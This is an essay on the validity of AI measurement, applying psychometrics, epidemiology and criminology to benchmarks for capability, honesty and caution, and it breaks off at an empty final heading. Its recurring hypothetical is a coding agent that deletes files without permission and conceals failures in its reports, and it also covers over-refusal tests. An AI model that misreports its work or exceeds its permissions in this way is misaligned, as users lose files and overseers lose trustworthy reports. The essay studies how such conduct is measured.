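# Validity of measurement instruments for AI systems: methods from psychometrics, epidemiology and criminology

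## Measuring properties that cannot be observed directly

The validity of a measurement is the degree to which evidence supports the meaning people give to its result. Most of what developers, regulators and customers want to know about an AI system raises a question of validity, because nobody can directly observe how capable, honest or careful a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) is. They infer these properties from its answers to test questions and questionnaires, a second model's grades of its answers, or the number of incidents in which it caused damage. Psychologists, epidemiologists and criminologists make the same kind of inference about people, and psychologists, who have done so for over a century, know a good deal about how it goes wrong.

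Psychometricians call a property that cannot be observed directly a construct, and they infer it from indicators. Intelligence is the standard example. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a framework for checking claims about AI evaluations, separates constructs from things that testers can simply count. Testers can count the share of textbook linear algebra questions that a system gets right, but "mathematical reasoning" is a construct that they have to infer from evidence such as those answers. The answers are weak evidence if the system saw the textbook during training.

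Honesty and caution are constructs because they cannot be observed directly. A false statement from a model may be a lie or a mistake, and the transcript looks the same either way. A coding agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) that stops for confirmation before deleting files may be responding to the danger, or training may have left it with a habit of stopping before every action. Because one act can have several explanations, testers need to observe many acts in many situations. Calling a model cautious on that evidence means only that its behavior follows a pattern. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of research that applies psychological measurement to these models, likewise defines constructs as systematic patterns of response and makes no claim about underlying psychological states.

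Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* that measuring only what can be counted works when a system's job is known in advance. Someone who wants a program to drive a car should test its driving. But people give general-purpose systems jobs that no tester listed, and predicting performance on those jobs requires measuring a property that carries over between tasks, such as spatial reasoning. The evidence in the paper that such properties predict later outcomes comes from people (cognitive ability and self-esteem predict school grades, for example), and the same still has to be shown for AI systems. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far when they claim that, if a system is strong in communication, clinical reasoning and problem solving, we could confidently predict its performance as a medical assistant without testing it on specific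 tasks.

### True score and error

An instrument is the whole procedure that turns observations into a score: the items (single questions or tasks), the scoring rules and the conditions of use. Classical test theory, the older of the two main statistical theories of testing, splits any observed score X into two parts:

X = T + E

T is the true score, the average that would come out if one could repeat the measurement endlessly under the same conditions. E is random error, whatever pushed this particular measurement away from that average: a lucky guess, a misread word or, for a language model, the element of chance in how it picks its next word. If the errors have nothing to do with the true scores, the variances add up, and reliability is the share of the total that belongs to the true scores:

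reliability = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

Suppose a bathroom scale always reads three kilos too high. A person of 70 kg steps on it three times and sees 73.0, 73.1 and 72.9. If a thousand adults whose weights have a standard deviation of 15 kg use the scale, the variance of the true scores is 225, the error variance is about 0.01, and reliability is above 0.9999. The extra three kilos don't affect reliability, because adding a constant to every reading leaves the differences between people unchanged. In the equation, the extra kilos are part of T, which is 73 for the 70 kg person. T is "true" only in the sense of being repeatable, so it can differ from the person's actual weight.

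Whether a scale's readings are valid depends on their use. A scale that always reads three kilos too high is fine for ranking people by weight or tracking one person's weight during a diet. It is not valid for deciding who is under a 72 kg limit, because a person who weighs 70 kg would fail. It would be a poor measure of physical fitness even if the error were corrected. A different scale might read 66, 75 and 69 kg for the same 70 kg person. The average of those readings is correct, but a single reading is of little use because it can be several kilos off.

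AI evaluations can have a consistent error, like a scale that always reads a few kilos too high. Many evaluations now use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs, and some judges favour whichever of two answers comes first. Truong and Koyejo point out in their 2026 textbook, *AI Measurement Science*, that such a bias can be perfectly reliable, so a reliability analysis will miss it.

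### Building a questionnaire

*Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* (Boateng, Neilands and colleagues, 2018) divides building an instrument into nine steps, from defining the property to testing validity. Willingness to take risks, the opposite of caution, is a convenient example because psychologists have built several instruments to measure it and have argued about whether they work.

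Researchers first have to define the property they want to measure, and this involves a choice. For example, Weber, Blais and Betz (2002), in *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale*, treated risk-taking as something that may differ between areas of life, and wrote separate items for financial, health and safety, recreational, ethical and social risks. Zhang, Highhouse and Nye (2019), in *Development and validation of the General Risk Propensity Scale (GRiPS)*, set out to measure a single general disposition to take risks.

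The next step is to write the items. The scale's web page, *General Risk Propensity Scale (GRiPS)*, lists all eight, including "I commonly make risky decisions" and "Taking risks makes life more fun". Respondents rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the score is the mean. Answers of 4, 3, 4, 2, 3, 3, 5 and 4 give a score of 3.5. A list this short normally starts out longer. Boateng and colleagues advise writing at least twice as many items as the final version needs. Experts who did not write the items, typically five to seven, judge whether each one belongs. Then a few people from the intended population answer the draft while explaining how they arrive at each answer. One team developing a scale about people who inject drugs together held seven such interviews and dropped eight items.

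Researchers next give the draft questionnaire to a sample of people. A common rule of thumb is ten respondents per item, but other authors recommend 200 or 300 people regardless of the number of items. Zhang and colleagues had 1,523 participants across five studies.

With the answers in hand, the builders look at which items vary together. The usual model, which Sühr, Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) set out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, treats the answer to item i as

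Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where ξ is the person's level of the trait, αᵢ is the item's baseline, λᵢ (the loading) is how steeply the answer rises with the trait, and εᵢ is whatever is left over. If two items both depend on ξ and on nothing else in common, their answers must correlate, and when all the variables are in standard units the correlation is the product of the loadings. Loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 produce a correlation of 0.42. Factor analysis runs this backwards, from the table of correlations to the loadings that would best explain it. A loading of 0.3 means that the trait accounts for 0.3², or 9%, of the variation in an item, which Boateng and colleagues consider inadequate; they report a common recommendation to keep items at 0.4 and above.

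Sometimes the analysis shows that the definition was too simple. Frey, Duncan and Weber (2020), in *Towards a Typology of Risk Preference*, gave 3,123 American adults the 30-item successor of the 2002 questionnaire. A model with one general factor explained 19% of the variation and fitted badly. A model with a general factor and six specific ones explained 44%, of which the general factor accounted for 38%, or about 17% of all the variation. So people do have a general taste for risk, but the specific areas together explain more of the variation. Caution in a language model may well be similar. Only data from many models can settle whether those that refuse dangerous chemistry questions also take care with a user's files.

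Large samples of models are hard to obtain. Wang and colleagues cite a factor analysis of 29 language models on 27 cognitive tasks, which found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. The rule of ten models per task would have required 270 models. Ye and colleagues report that other analyses found one general factor instead, and they attribute the disagreement to differences in the models and benchmarks. Having barely one model per task could also make the results unstable.

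The simplest way to check an instrument's reliability is to give it to the same people twice. Nießen, Groskurth and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Proneness Short Scale (R-1)*, measured risk proneness with a single question, answered from 1 to 7. In Britain, 111 people answered it twice, about four weeks apart, and their two sets of answers correlated at 0.76. Among 117 Germans, the correlation was 0.83. Roughly three quarters of the variation in the British answers therefore reflects lasting differences between people. Many instruments for the trait are less reliable. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents. They estimated reliability at 0.61 for people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks, and at only 0.25 for behavioural tasks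 such as choosing between lotteries or pumping up a simulated balloon. The low figure for the tasks is surprising, since they record what people do, and it means that about three quarters of the variation in their scores is noise.

Even a reliable score needs outside evidence that it is valid. Nießen and colleagues' single question correlated at 0.73 with sensation seeking, a close relative of risk-taking, and at about zero with premeditation and perseverance, as a valid measure should. Zhang and colleagues found that their eight items improved the prediction of work, academic and life outcomes over existing personality and risk questionnaires alone. Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026), in *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, asked 760 people how often they did various risky things. General risk preference predicted the answers when it was the only predictor,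 but no longer did once impulsivity, sensation seeking and other traits were added to the model. Because sensation seeking overlaps so much with risk-taking, the questionnaires may still measure something, but the result raises the question of whether it is distinct enough to need its own name. The outcome was also self-reported, so the study could not compare people's answers with their observed conduct.

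Finally, a score such as 3.5 or 6 is hard to interpret without norms, which are the scores of a reference population. An answer of 6 on the single question is 1.2 standard deviations above the British mean and 1.4 above the German mean. It is unclear what the reference population would be for AI systems. Wang and colleagues ask whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two successive OpenAI models, even belong to the same population.

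### From psychological tests to AI systems

Builders of AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, have mostly skipped several of these steps. Ye and colleagues report that they collect questions with known answers, report average accuracy, and often use the choice of tasks in place of a definition of the ability. They get reliability by using many tasks. BIG-Bench, one of the large collections, has more than 200. Adding tasks reduces random error but does not remove systematic error, just as a thousand more weighings on the bathroom scale would still average 73.

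Ye and colleagues trace the link between psychometrics and AI to 1964, when Evans wrote a program that could solve parts of intelligence tests. In the early 2000s, advocates of "psychometric AI" wanted to build systems that would excel at every established test of mental ability. In 2023, Wang and colleagues instead proposed borrowing the methods of psychometrics while being wary of its tests. Testers would identify the constructs that explain how AI systems perform, build items for them, and then check reliability and validity on AI systems. Indicators that work for humans can mislead when applied to AI. Quick processing is associated with intelligence in people, but small language models tend to be the quick ones, and their speed isn't taken as a sign of greater intelligence.

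Sühr and colleagues compare giving a language model a personality test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. The factor loadings behind such a test come from a particular human population, in their example English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and may not hold for a model. This seems the right starting assumption, and it still allows for human constructs that turn out to fit. Sühr and colleagues themselves accept recalibrated human tests. Truong and Koyejo have since developed a full course on the subject, in which they treat every evaluation as an inference from a system's responses to an underlying property and work through the statistics this requires.

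### Attributes, frequencies and hidden conduct

Psychometrics estimates an attribute of an individual, such as how capable or how cautious a given AI model is. Even a good estimate of that attribute would not show how many users lost their files last month. Epidemiology provides methods for that kind of question, because it estimates how often a condition occurs in a population and how much it burdens that population. Epidemiologists need a case definition (a written rule for what counts), a denominator, and severity weights that let them add different harms on one scale. Criminology faces the further difficulty that people have reason to hide the conduct it studies. Police records include only the offences that someone noticed, someone reported and an officer wrote down. Criminologists call the unrecorded offences the dark figure and estimate it by other methods, such as asking a random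 sample of households what crimes they have suffered.

A hypothetical example shows how the recorded rate of incidents, their severity-weighted burden and their true number can differ. Suppose people use a coding agent in a million sessions a month and report that it deleted something without permission in 200 of them. The recorded rate is 2 in 10,000. In 190 of these sessions the user lost a few minutes (weight 1), and in the other 10 the user lost months of work (weight 50). The burden is 190 + 500 = 690, and the ten serious incidents account for 72% of it. Suppose also that an audit of randomly chosen sessions suggests that users report only two in five such deletions. The true number would then be 500, with 300 of them unreported.

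The developer releases a more cautious version that deletes things half as often per session, but usage grows fivefold, so deletions rise from 500 to 1,250 a month. The model has improved on the attribute, but its users as a group are worse off. It would also be unsafe to apply the two-in-five figure to sessions in which the agent's closing summary omitted the deletion, because those users were the least likely to notice it.

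## What validity means and how a property is defined for testing

A coding agent that deletes a file and omits the deletion from its closing summary looks dishonest. Suppose a developer tests its model for this kind of conduct, gets good results and tells customers that the model is honest. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what would justify such a claim. Some think a test itself can be valid, while others think only a particular interpretation or use of its scores can be. They also disagree about whether a property has to exist before anyone can measure it. The evidence the developer needs depends on which views are right.

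### A network of predictions

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what publishers should investigate before they release a test. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), who had both taken part, explained the main idea from that work in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. The established ways of validating a test all needed something to check it against. An employer can compare aptitude test scores with later job performance, which is criterion evidence. A teacher can list the words that pupils should be able to spell and draw the test from that list. Neither method works for anxiety or honesty, because no single outcome settles how anxious or honest a person is, and there is no agreed list of everything that either property includes.

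Cronbach and Meehl proposed to define a construct by the laws in which it occurs. They called the whole set of laws a nomological network. The laws connect constructs with each other and with things that people can observe. At least a few must involve observations, or the network could never be shown to be wrong. The claim that a test measures anxiety then leads to predictions. In their example, scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. The test could be measuring anxiety or academic ambition. Further studies find that the scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is, at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Ambition should correlate with career aims, so the last result rules it out as the explanation and leaves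 anxiety.

The developer would therefore have to write down what else should be true of an honest model. For example, it should give the same factual answer whether or not the answer embarrasses the developer, and it should report its mistakes even when the user is unlikely to notice them. Its honesty should depend little on how much it knows. The test scores would then have to fit these predictions. Cronbach and Meehl also mention experiments in which people took a test under instructions to tell the truth and under instructions to make themselves look good to an employer. If scores differ widely between the two, they can reflect a person's typical behavior only to a limited extent. Testers can run this experiment on a language model in minutes by changing the instructions that come before the questions.

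Validation would estimate a degree of validity, sometimes only as a range. Suppose creativity is defined as unrelated to knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge. At least 0.40², or 16%, of the reliable variation in its scores is then irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with performance on a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, at least 0.60², or 36%, is tentatively relevant. The share that reflects creativity then lies between 36% and 84%. The same calculation would work for an honesty test that correlated with general knowledge.

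When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment. If a model that scored well on the honesty test goes on to hide its errors from customers, the developer can discard the test or decide that honesty in answering questions and honesty in reporting work are two properties. Cronbach and Meehl allow either, but they require new data before anyone publishes the revised theory. This freedom is the weak point of their account, because a vague enough nomological network can be revised to fit almost any result. They admitted that psychology's networks were vague and that nobody yet knew precisely what anxiety was. More recently, *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* argued for replacing these networks with more pragmatic theories, judged by how well they explain. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, instead blames neglect of the method. He argues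 that few researchers have followed the 1955 advice and quantified a network, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. The network for AI systems is probably less developed than the one for anxiety was in 1955, because researchers have had only a few years to learn which behaviors go together. That seems to me a reason to write the predictions down before testing, so that the results can contradict them.

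### Whether the use of a score matters

Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a single overall judgment about what scores mean and about the actions people take because of them. Cronbach and Meehl had already written that one validates a principle for making inferences, not a test. Messick added the consequences of using the scores. The evidence comes under six headings: content (whether the items cover the construct), substantive (whether test-takers use the processes the theory supposes), structural (whether the scoring rule matches the way the construct's parts combine), generalizability (whether results hold for other tasks and settings), external (whether scores relate to other measures as expected), and consequential (what follows from interpreting and using the scores).

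On this view, the validity of the honesty test depends on what customers will do with the result. A hospital might take the word "honest" as permission to stop checking the model's summaries of patient records. The developer would then need evidence about those summaries and should look for harm caused by leaving them unchecked. Harm does not automatically make a test invalid. The test has worked if a developer loses a contract because its model does mislead users. But if the contract is lost because the graders counted "I don't know" as evasion, the harm comes from a flaw in the measurement, which is the kind of harm Messick wants testers to find.

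Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that "validity" now covers two incompatible concerns, the meaning of scores and the case for using them, and that the confusion has held back both theory and practice. The objection has some force, because even good evidence that a score reflects honesty cannot show that a hospital should buy the model. That decision also depends on the price, the alternatives and the consequences of a mistake. Messick answered such critics that values had always been part of testing and were better made explicit. Calling a model "honest", for example, also praises it. Shepard (2016), in *Validity Reprise and Progress*, adds that people design tests for a purpose and should organize validation around it. But she thinks Messick was wrong to lay out his theory as a matrix, because this separated aspects of validity that belong together.

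The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish together, supports her view that meaning and use belong together. It defines validity as how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of the scores for a proposed use. Cizek is right that meaning and use need different evidence, but a developer that had studied only the meaning of its honesty score would have no evidence to give the hospital about its summaries.

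### An argument from score to decision

*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) provides a procedure, including the starting point that Messick's six headings lack. The tester first states every claim that the proposed interpretation and use depend on, then evaluates the claims. They usually form a chain with four links. Suppose the developer gives its agent 300 tasks in which something goes wrong, finds that the agent reports the problem in 291 of them, and advises customers they can stop reviewing the reports. The argument would run as follows.

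- **Scoring:** the graders labelled the 300 reports correctly.
- **Generalization:** another 300 tasks of the same kind would give a result close to 97%.
- **Extrapolation:** the agent reports problems about as often in customers' own projects, where the work takes longer and nobody planted the fault.
- **Decision:** a customer can tolerate the misleading reports that remain.

If a firm's agents run into trouble 10,000 times a month, a 3% rate means 300 misleading reports a month. The generalization link makes this estimate uncertain. With nine misleading reports in 300, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 5.6%, so the firm should expect between 160 and 560 a month. More careful grading would not strengthen the extrapolation link, for which the developer has no evidence yet.

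An argument for a test's validity can omit an assumption without its author noticing. Messick discusses Kane's example of a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. The argument had seven assumptions, but none concerned the use of a total score, which lets strength in one algebra skill make up for weakness in another. A total honesty score for an AI system would have the same problem if many truthful reports about trivial faults outweighed a few concealed deletions.

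Borsboom (2009), in *Educational Measurement (4th ed.)*, a review of the handbook of that name, makes the more basic complaint that Kane's chapter on validation never defines validity. Borsboom imagines a test score made by multiplying a person's year of birth by their height and dividing by the square root of the number in their postal code. Borsboom is certain that someone could find a use for this score and defend it with an argument of Kane's type, yet it would be far-fetched to say that the score measured anything. Kane's requirement that interpretations be clearly stated and free of doubtful inferences partly answers this objection. No one would have evidence that the score measured intelligence, although it might predict, say, insurance claims without measuring a trait. The requirement rules out unsupported interpretations but leaves open what would make a claim of measurement true.

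### Whether the property has to exist

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. By this definition, a mercury thermometer is a valid test of temperature because heat exists and makes mercury expand, regardless of how anyone uses the reading.

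Under this definition, a correlation between honesty and test scores is not enough to make an honesty test valid. Suppose larger models score higher because they know more and make fewer false statements by accident, and also happen to be more honest for some unrelated reason. Scores will then rise with honesty even though honesty does not affect them. To support the causal claim, the developer would have to find what makes the model honest, change only that, and see the scores change. Psychologists can rarely do this with people. AI researchers can retrain a copy of a model, or alter its internal activity while it runs, and repeat the test, so the hardest demand in the psychological literature may be easier to meet for AI. They would still have to show that they had changed honesty rather than, for instance, the model's readiness to apologize.

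Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a statistical model of differences between individuals cannot be read as a causal account of any single individual. A study of 50 language models might show that differences in honesty produce differences in scores without showing that honesty produces a particular model's truthful answers. That would take evidence about the processes inside that model.

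Honesty may also be more than one property. If a tester averages separate scores for lying, flattery and overstated confidence, the result may be a composite, like a cost-of-living index that adds up rent and food. Borsboom points out that no single attribute underlies every item in such a score, so it makes no sense to ask which construct it measures, and requiring the items to correlate would be a mistake. A composite can still be useful, but a customer should not expect it to predict a kind of dishonesty it leaves out.

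Critics of the causal definition can reply that it sets a standard nobody knows how to meet, since the existence of a trait like honesty is what is in doubt. Borsboom answers that defining something is a different task from proving it. We can define a true statement as one that corresponds to the facts without having a method for establishing every fact. I find this convincing as a defense of the definition, but a developer still needs networks and arguments for the evidence. In practice the accounts are easier to combine than the dispute suggests. Kane's chain is a good way to organize the evidence, and the causal question matters most when a developer goes from "admitted the problem in 97% of these tasks" to "honest". A developer who cannot answer that question can report just the narrower statement, which does not require a trait.

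### From a vague idea to a score

All four accounts assume that the tester has defined "honest". Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe how to get from a word to a number, using a framework adapted from the political scientists Adcock and Collier. It has four levels: the background concept, the systematized concept, the measurement instruments and the measurements. The hypothetical test of the coding agent can illustrate each level.

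The background concept is everything people mean by the word. For honesty, this includes not stating falsehoods, not misleading by omission, admitting uncertainty and perhaps keeping promises. People disagree about borderline cases, such as whether a tactful silence is dishonest or whether a model playing a fictional character is lying.

To systematize the concept, the builders give it a narrower, explicit definition and connect it with things they can observe. They might decide to cover only an agent's reports on its own work, and to call a report honest if it would not give the reader a false idea of what the agent did, judged against the session log. They would then choose indicators of a misleading report, such as a claim of success for a failed step, an omitted harmful action, or a made-up explanation. They also have to specify how the indicators combine, and in this example any one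 of them makes a report misleading. Wallach and colleagues require the definition to specify whether the concept causes the observable events or consists of them. Here, honest reporting consists of what the reports contain. The builders have not claimed that a trait produces it, so Borsboom's causal question does not yet arise.

The instrument consists of tasks with planted faults, written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, people or a language model to apply the guidelines, and a rule for adding up the results. Programmers can follow a session log but are expensive, while cheaper annotators may need a lot of training. A pilot study would probably reveal ambiguities, such as whether "the tests should now pass" is a claim of success if the agent never ran the tests. Finally, the builders choose a population of sessions, draw a sample and apply the instrument to get measurements,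 such as 291 honest reports out of 300. They then have to examine the validity of these measurements, and may need to revisit the definition based on what they find.

Wallach and colleagues separate the levels so that people can tell whether they disagree about the concept or the instrument. A customer who thinks a concealed deletion should count for more than a made-up explanation is questioning the concept, and needs no statistics to do so. If an engineer discovers that the graders overlook omissions, the dispute is about the instrument. When the definition exists only in the code and the grading instructions, customers have no practical way to dispute it.

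Builders of AI tests often skip the second level. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, gives the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping in language models. Their designers went straight from a broad definition to a procedure that relied on crowdworkers, who had to use their own, possibly contradictory ideas of what a stereotype is. The choice of definition can change the results a great deal. The paper mentions one definition of hate speech that covers speech promoting violence, and another that covers speech denying the basic standing of vulnerable groups. A post that calls a group inferior without urging anyone to harm it counts only under the second. Wallach and colleagues concede that the framework will often only show how far a test falls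 short of its designers' hopes, and that better measurements do not guarantee better policy.

### Covering too little and picking up too much

Once the builders have defined the concept, they can assess content validity, the degree to which an instrument covers all the relevant aspects of that concept. Cronbach and Meehl's ideal method is to define the full set of possible items and sample from it systematically. Items can all be relevant and still leave out part of the concept. If every planted fault in the honesty test were a missing file, each task would be a fair test of honest reporting, but the set would not cover deletions, failed tests or leaked passwords. Messick calls this incomplete coverage construct underrepresentation.

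Gaps in what a test covers can be hard to notice when its questions are borrowed. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, points to tests that reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Contestants may not use calculators, so the problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. This does no harm in a student competition, but a benchmark made from these problems is a poor test of how a model handles large numbers.

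A test can also measure things unrelated to the construct, which Messick calls construct-irrelevant variance. This can make the test too hard for some test-takers, as when a chemistry exam contains so much text that slow readers fail it. It can also make the test too easy, as when a musician who is supposed to sight-read already knows the piece. Both problems occur in tests of language models. Bean and colleagues report that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require answers in a structured format such as JSON, a notation for passing data between programs. A model that solves the problem but gets the format wrong may receive no credit. A benchmark can also be too easy for a model whose training data included the questions.

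Skill is an obvious thing for a test of honesty to measure by accident. Suppose two agents each attempt 200 ordinary programming tasks without planted faults. Agent A fails at 100 of them and conceals the failure in 20 reports. Agent B fails at 40 and conceals the failure in 12 reports.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 200 | 200 |
| Tasks failed | 100 | 40 |
| Failures concealed | 20 | 12 |
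| Concealed, as a share of all tasks | 10% | 6% |
| Concealed, as a share of failures | 20% | 30% |

B looks more honest when hidden failures are counted as a share of all tasks, but only because it fails less often. When it does fail, it hides the failure more often than A does. Comparing the two per failure isn't quite fair either, because B's failures are probably on harder tasks, where a fault may be more difficult to describe. A customer who wants to know how often they will receive a misleading report should use the share of all tasks, and skill is relevant for that purpose. Messick makes the same point about reading ability, which distorts a score meant to reflect knowledge of a subject but belongs in a score meant to predict performance in a job that involves reading. Whether a source of variation is irrelevant depends on what the test's builders said they were measuring, so it is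 difficult to check when they haven't stated this.

### What benchmark builders report

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark builders define the property they test. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024 (from 2020 for the language conferences). They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened these for relevance and passed 522. Then 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. One expert answered a set of questions about each paper, and a second sorted the answers into categories for counting.

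Of the 445 papers, 78.2% define what their benchmark measures. The reviewers judged 47.8% of these definitions to be contested, meaning that the property has many possible definitions or no clear one. That leaves roughly 182 benchmarks, or 41% of the total, with a widely agreed definition. The shortage particularly affects safety, because alignment benchmarks often target properties such as harmlessness, whose meaning people dispute. A contested definition is still better than none, because readers can at least see which meaning the builders chose. The reviewers also found that 61.2% treat the property as a composite of several abilities. Many of the resulting total scores may be indexes in Borsboom's sense, and Bean and colleagues recommend measuring the components separately.

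The reviewers' own judgments were only moderately reliable. Two reviewers coded a random 46 of the papers independently, and their average agreement over 30 questions was 0.524 on the Brennan-Prediger kappa. This statistic removes the agreement one would expect if both had picked answers at random:

κ = (P − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where P is the share of papers on which the two agree and k is the number of possible answers. For a yes-or-no question, a kappa of 0.524 corresponds to agreement on 76% of papers, and for a question with four answers, to 64%. Reviewers working at that level would disagree about one paper in four on a simple yes or no. A figure such as 47.8%, which depends on an expert's sense of whether a definition is contested, could therefore have come out several points higher or lower with other reviewers. The broad picture would probably survive.

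Evidence of validity was less common than definitions. The reviewers found evidence for the benchmark's construct validity in 53.4% of the papers, but they counted generously. They included papers that cited their use of real-world tasks or merely suggested that their design better captured users' intentions. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks consist of complete real-world tasks, and only 31.2% of papers compare their results with a more realistic setting, the comparison that Kane's extrapolation step requires.

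Only 16.0% of the reviewed papers use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without them, readers can easily mistake chance for a real difference between models. On a benchmark of 200 questions, a score of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so a model that scores 83% may be no better. Only 35.2% of the papers compare their results with those of other benchmarks for a similar property. For the rest, readers cannot tell from the paper whether another test named after the same property would rank the models in the same order. The review covers papers from 2024 or earlier and excludes the private tests that AI developers run, so current practice could be better or worse.

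## Whether tests of the same property agree

If two tests both measure honesty, the models that do well on one should do well on the other. Psychologists call this convergent validity. They also look for discriminant validity, meaning that an honesty test agrees more closely with other honesty tests than with tests of caution or general knowledge. Checking both requires only a table of the models' scores on each test.

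### Two properties and two methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) treats every test as a combination of a trait and a method. A questionnaire score for honesty depends partly on honesty and partly on how the person answers questionnaires in general. To tell the two apart, researchers have to measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and put all the correlations between the scores in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

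Suppose testers measure honesty and caution in 200 language models. Each model fills in a questionnaire about itself, and then human raters read transcripts of its work. The invented results are as follows, with reliabilities in brackets.

| | Honesty, self-report | Caution, self-report | Honesty, rated | Caution, rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, self-report | (0.85) | | | |
| Caution, self-report | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
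| Honesty, rated | 0.10 | 0.00 | (0.80) | |
| Caution, rated | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.60 | (0.80) |

The two measures of honesty correlate at only 0.10, while self-reported honesty and self-reported caution, which have only the questionnaire in common, correlate at 0.60. Campbell and Fiske wanted the correlation between two measures of the same trait to be clearly above zero and higher than the correlations between different traits, even when those are measured by the same method. The honesty measures fall far short of that last requirement because their correlation is much lower than the one between honesty and caution on the questionnaire.

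The correlation between self-reported honesty and rated caution is zero, but it should be positive if honest models really are more cautious. If the two properties are unrelated and the two methods have nothing in common, the correlations imply that about 10% of the variation in each score reflects the property and 60% reflects the method. A model that has learned to describe itself favourably will claim to be both honest and cautious, and a rater who is impressed by a fluent transcript may credit the model with both. The matrix cannot show which method is at fault, or whether both are. A firm that chose its model by the questionnaire would mostly be selecting for favourable self-description.

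Real matrices can look just as bad. Campbell and Fiske reprinted data from 1934 on schoolchildren's honesty. Classmates' ratings of honesty correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy and at 0.78 with their ratings of "school drive", almost as high as the reliability of the honesty ratings (0.80). Those honesty ratings correlated at 0.12 with honesty scores from a word-association test.

Agreement between two methods is evidence of validity only if the methods are very different. Campbell and Fiske described reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones, with a continuum in between. An early matrix for language models, in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), compared two personality questionnaires, so agreement between them is closer to reliability. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior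 Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) also compares two questionnaires, but adds ratings of what the models wrote. It relies mainly on human raters because LLM judges might share biases with the models they rate.

### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Nobody designed the existing AI benchmarks as a matrix, with every property tested by every method, so Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted the idea to the benchmarks available. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept their builders said they measured. They then dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or ranked them unreliably because of answer formatting, and compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

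Capability benchmarks agreed with others that test the same property, but mostly agreed about as well with benchmarks that test different ones. Reasoning tests, for example, ranked the models much as other reasoning tests did, but so did knowledge tests. Many safety benchmarks disagreed even with others meant to test the same property. Correlations between two tests of refusal, or two tests of bias, were often near zero or negative. Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety tests are badly made, since "bias" may cover several largely unrelated properties. Tests of the same property can also seem to disagree because some models have had more practice on the tasks than others. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks became much more similar once the models had trained on each task before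 the test.

Some benchmarks seem to measure the wrong thing. BBQ, a test of social bias, uses questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). Developers often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result for a new commercial model, so buyers may mistake a reasoning score for a bias score.

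The study also found the method effects that Campbell and Fiske warned about. In a regression on benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a format raised the correlation between two benchmarks about twice as much as sharing a concept (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Formats included multiple choice and free answers graded by an LLM judge. The benchmarks did not vary format independently of concept, so the regression cannot fully separate the two effects. But one multiple-choice refusal test ranked models more like other multiple-choice tests than like refusal tests graded by an LLM judge.

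Desai and colleagues present refusal and over-refusal (turning down harmless requests) as an exception, two safety concepts that benchmarks do distinguish. Models that score well on one tend to score badly on the other. I am less sure that this shows two properties. I would also expect a strong inverse correlation if both kinds of test measured one property, readiness to refuse, and scored it in opposite directions.

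### From correlations to a common factor

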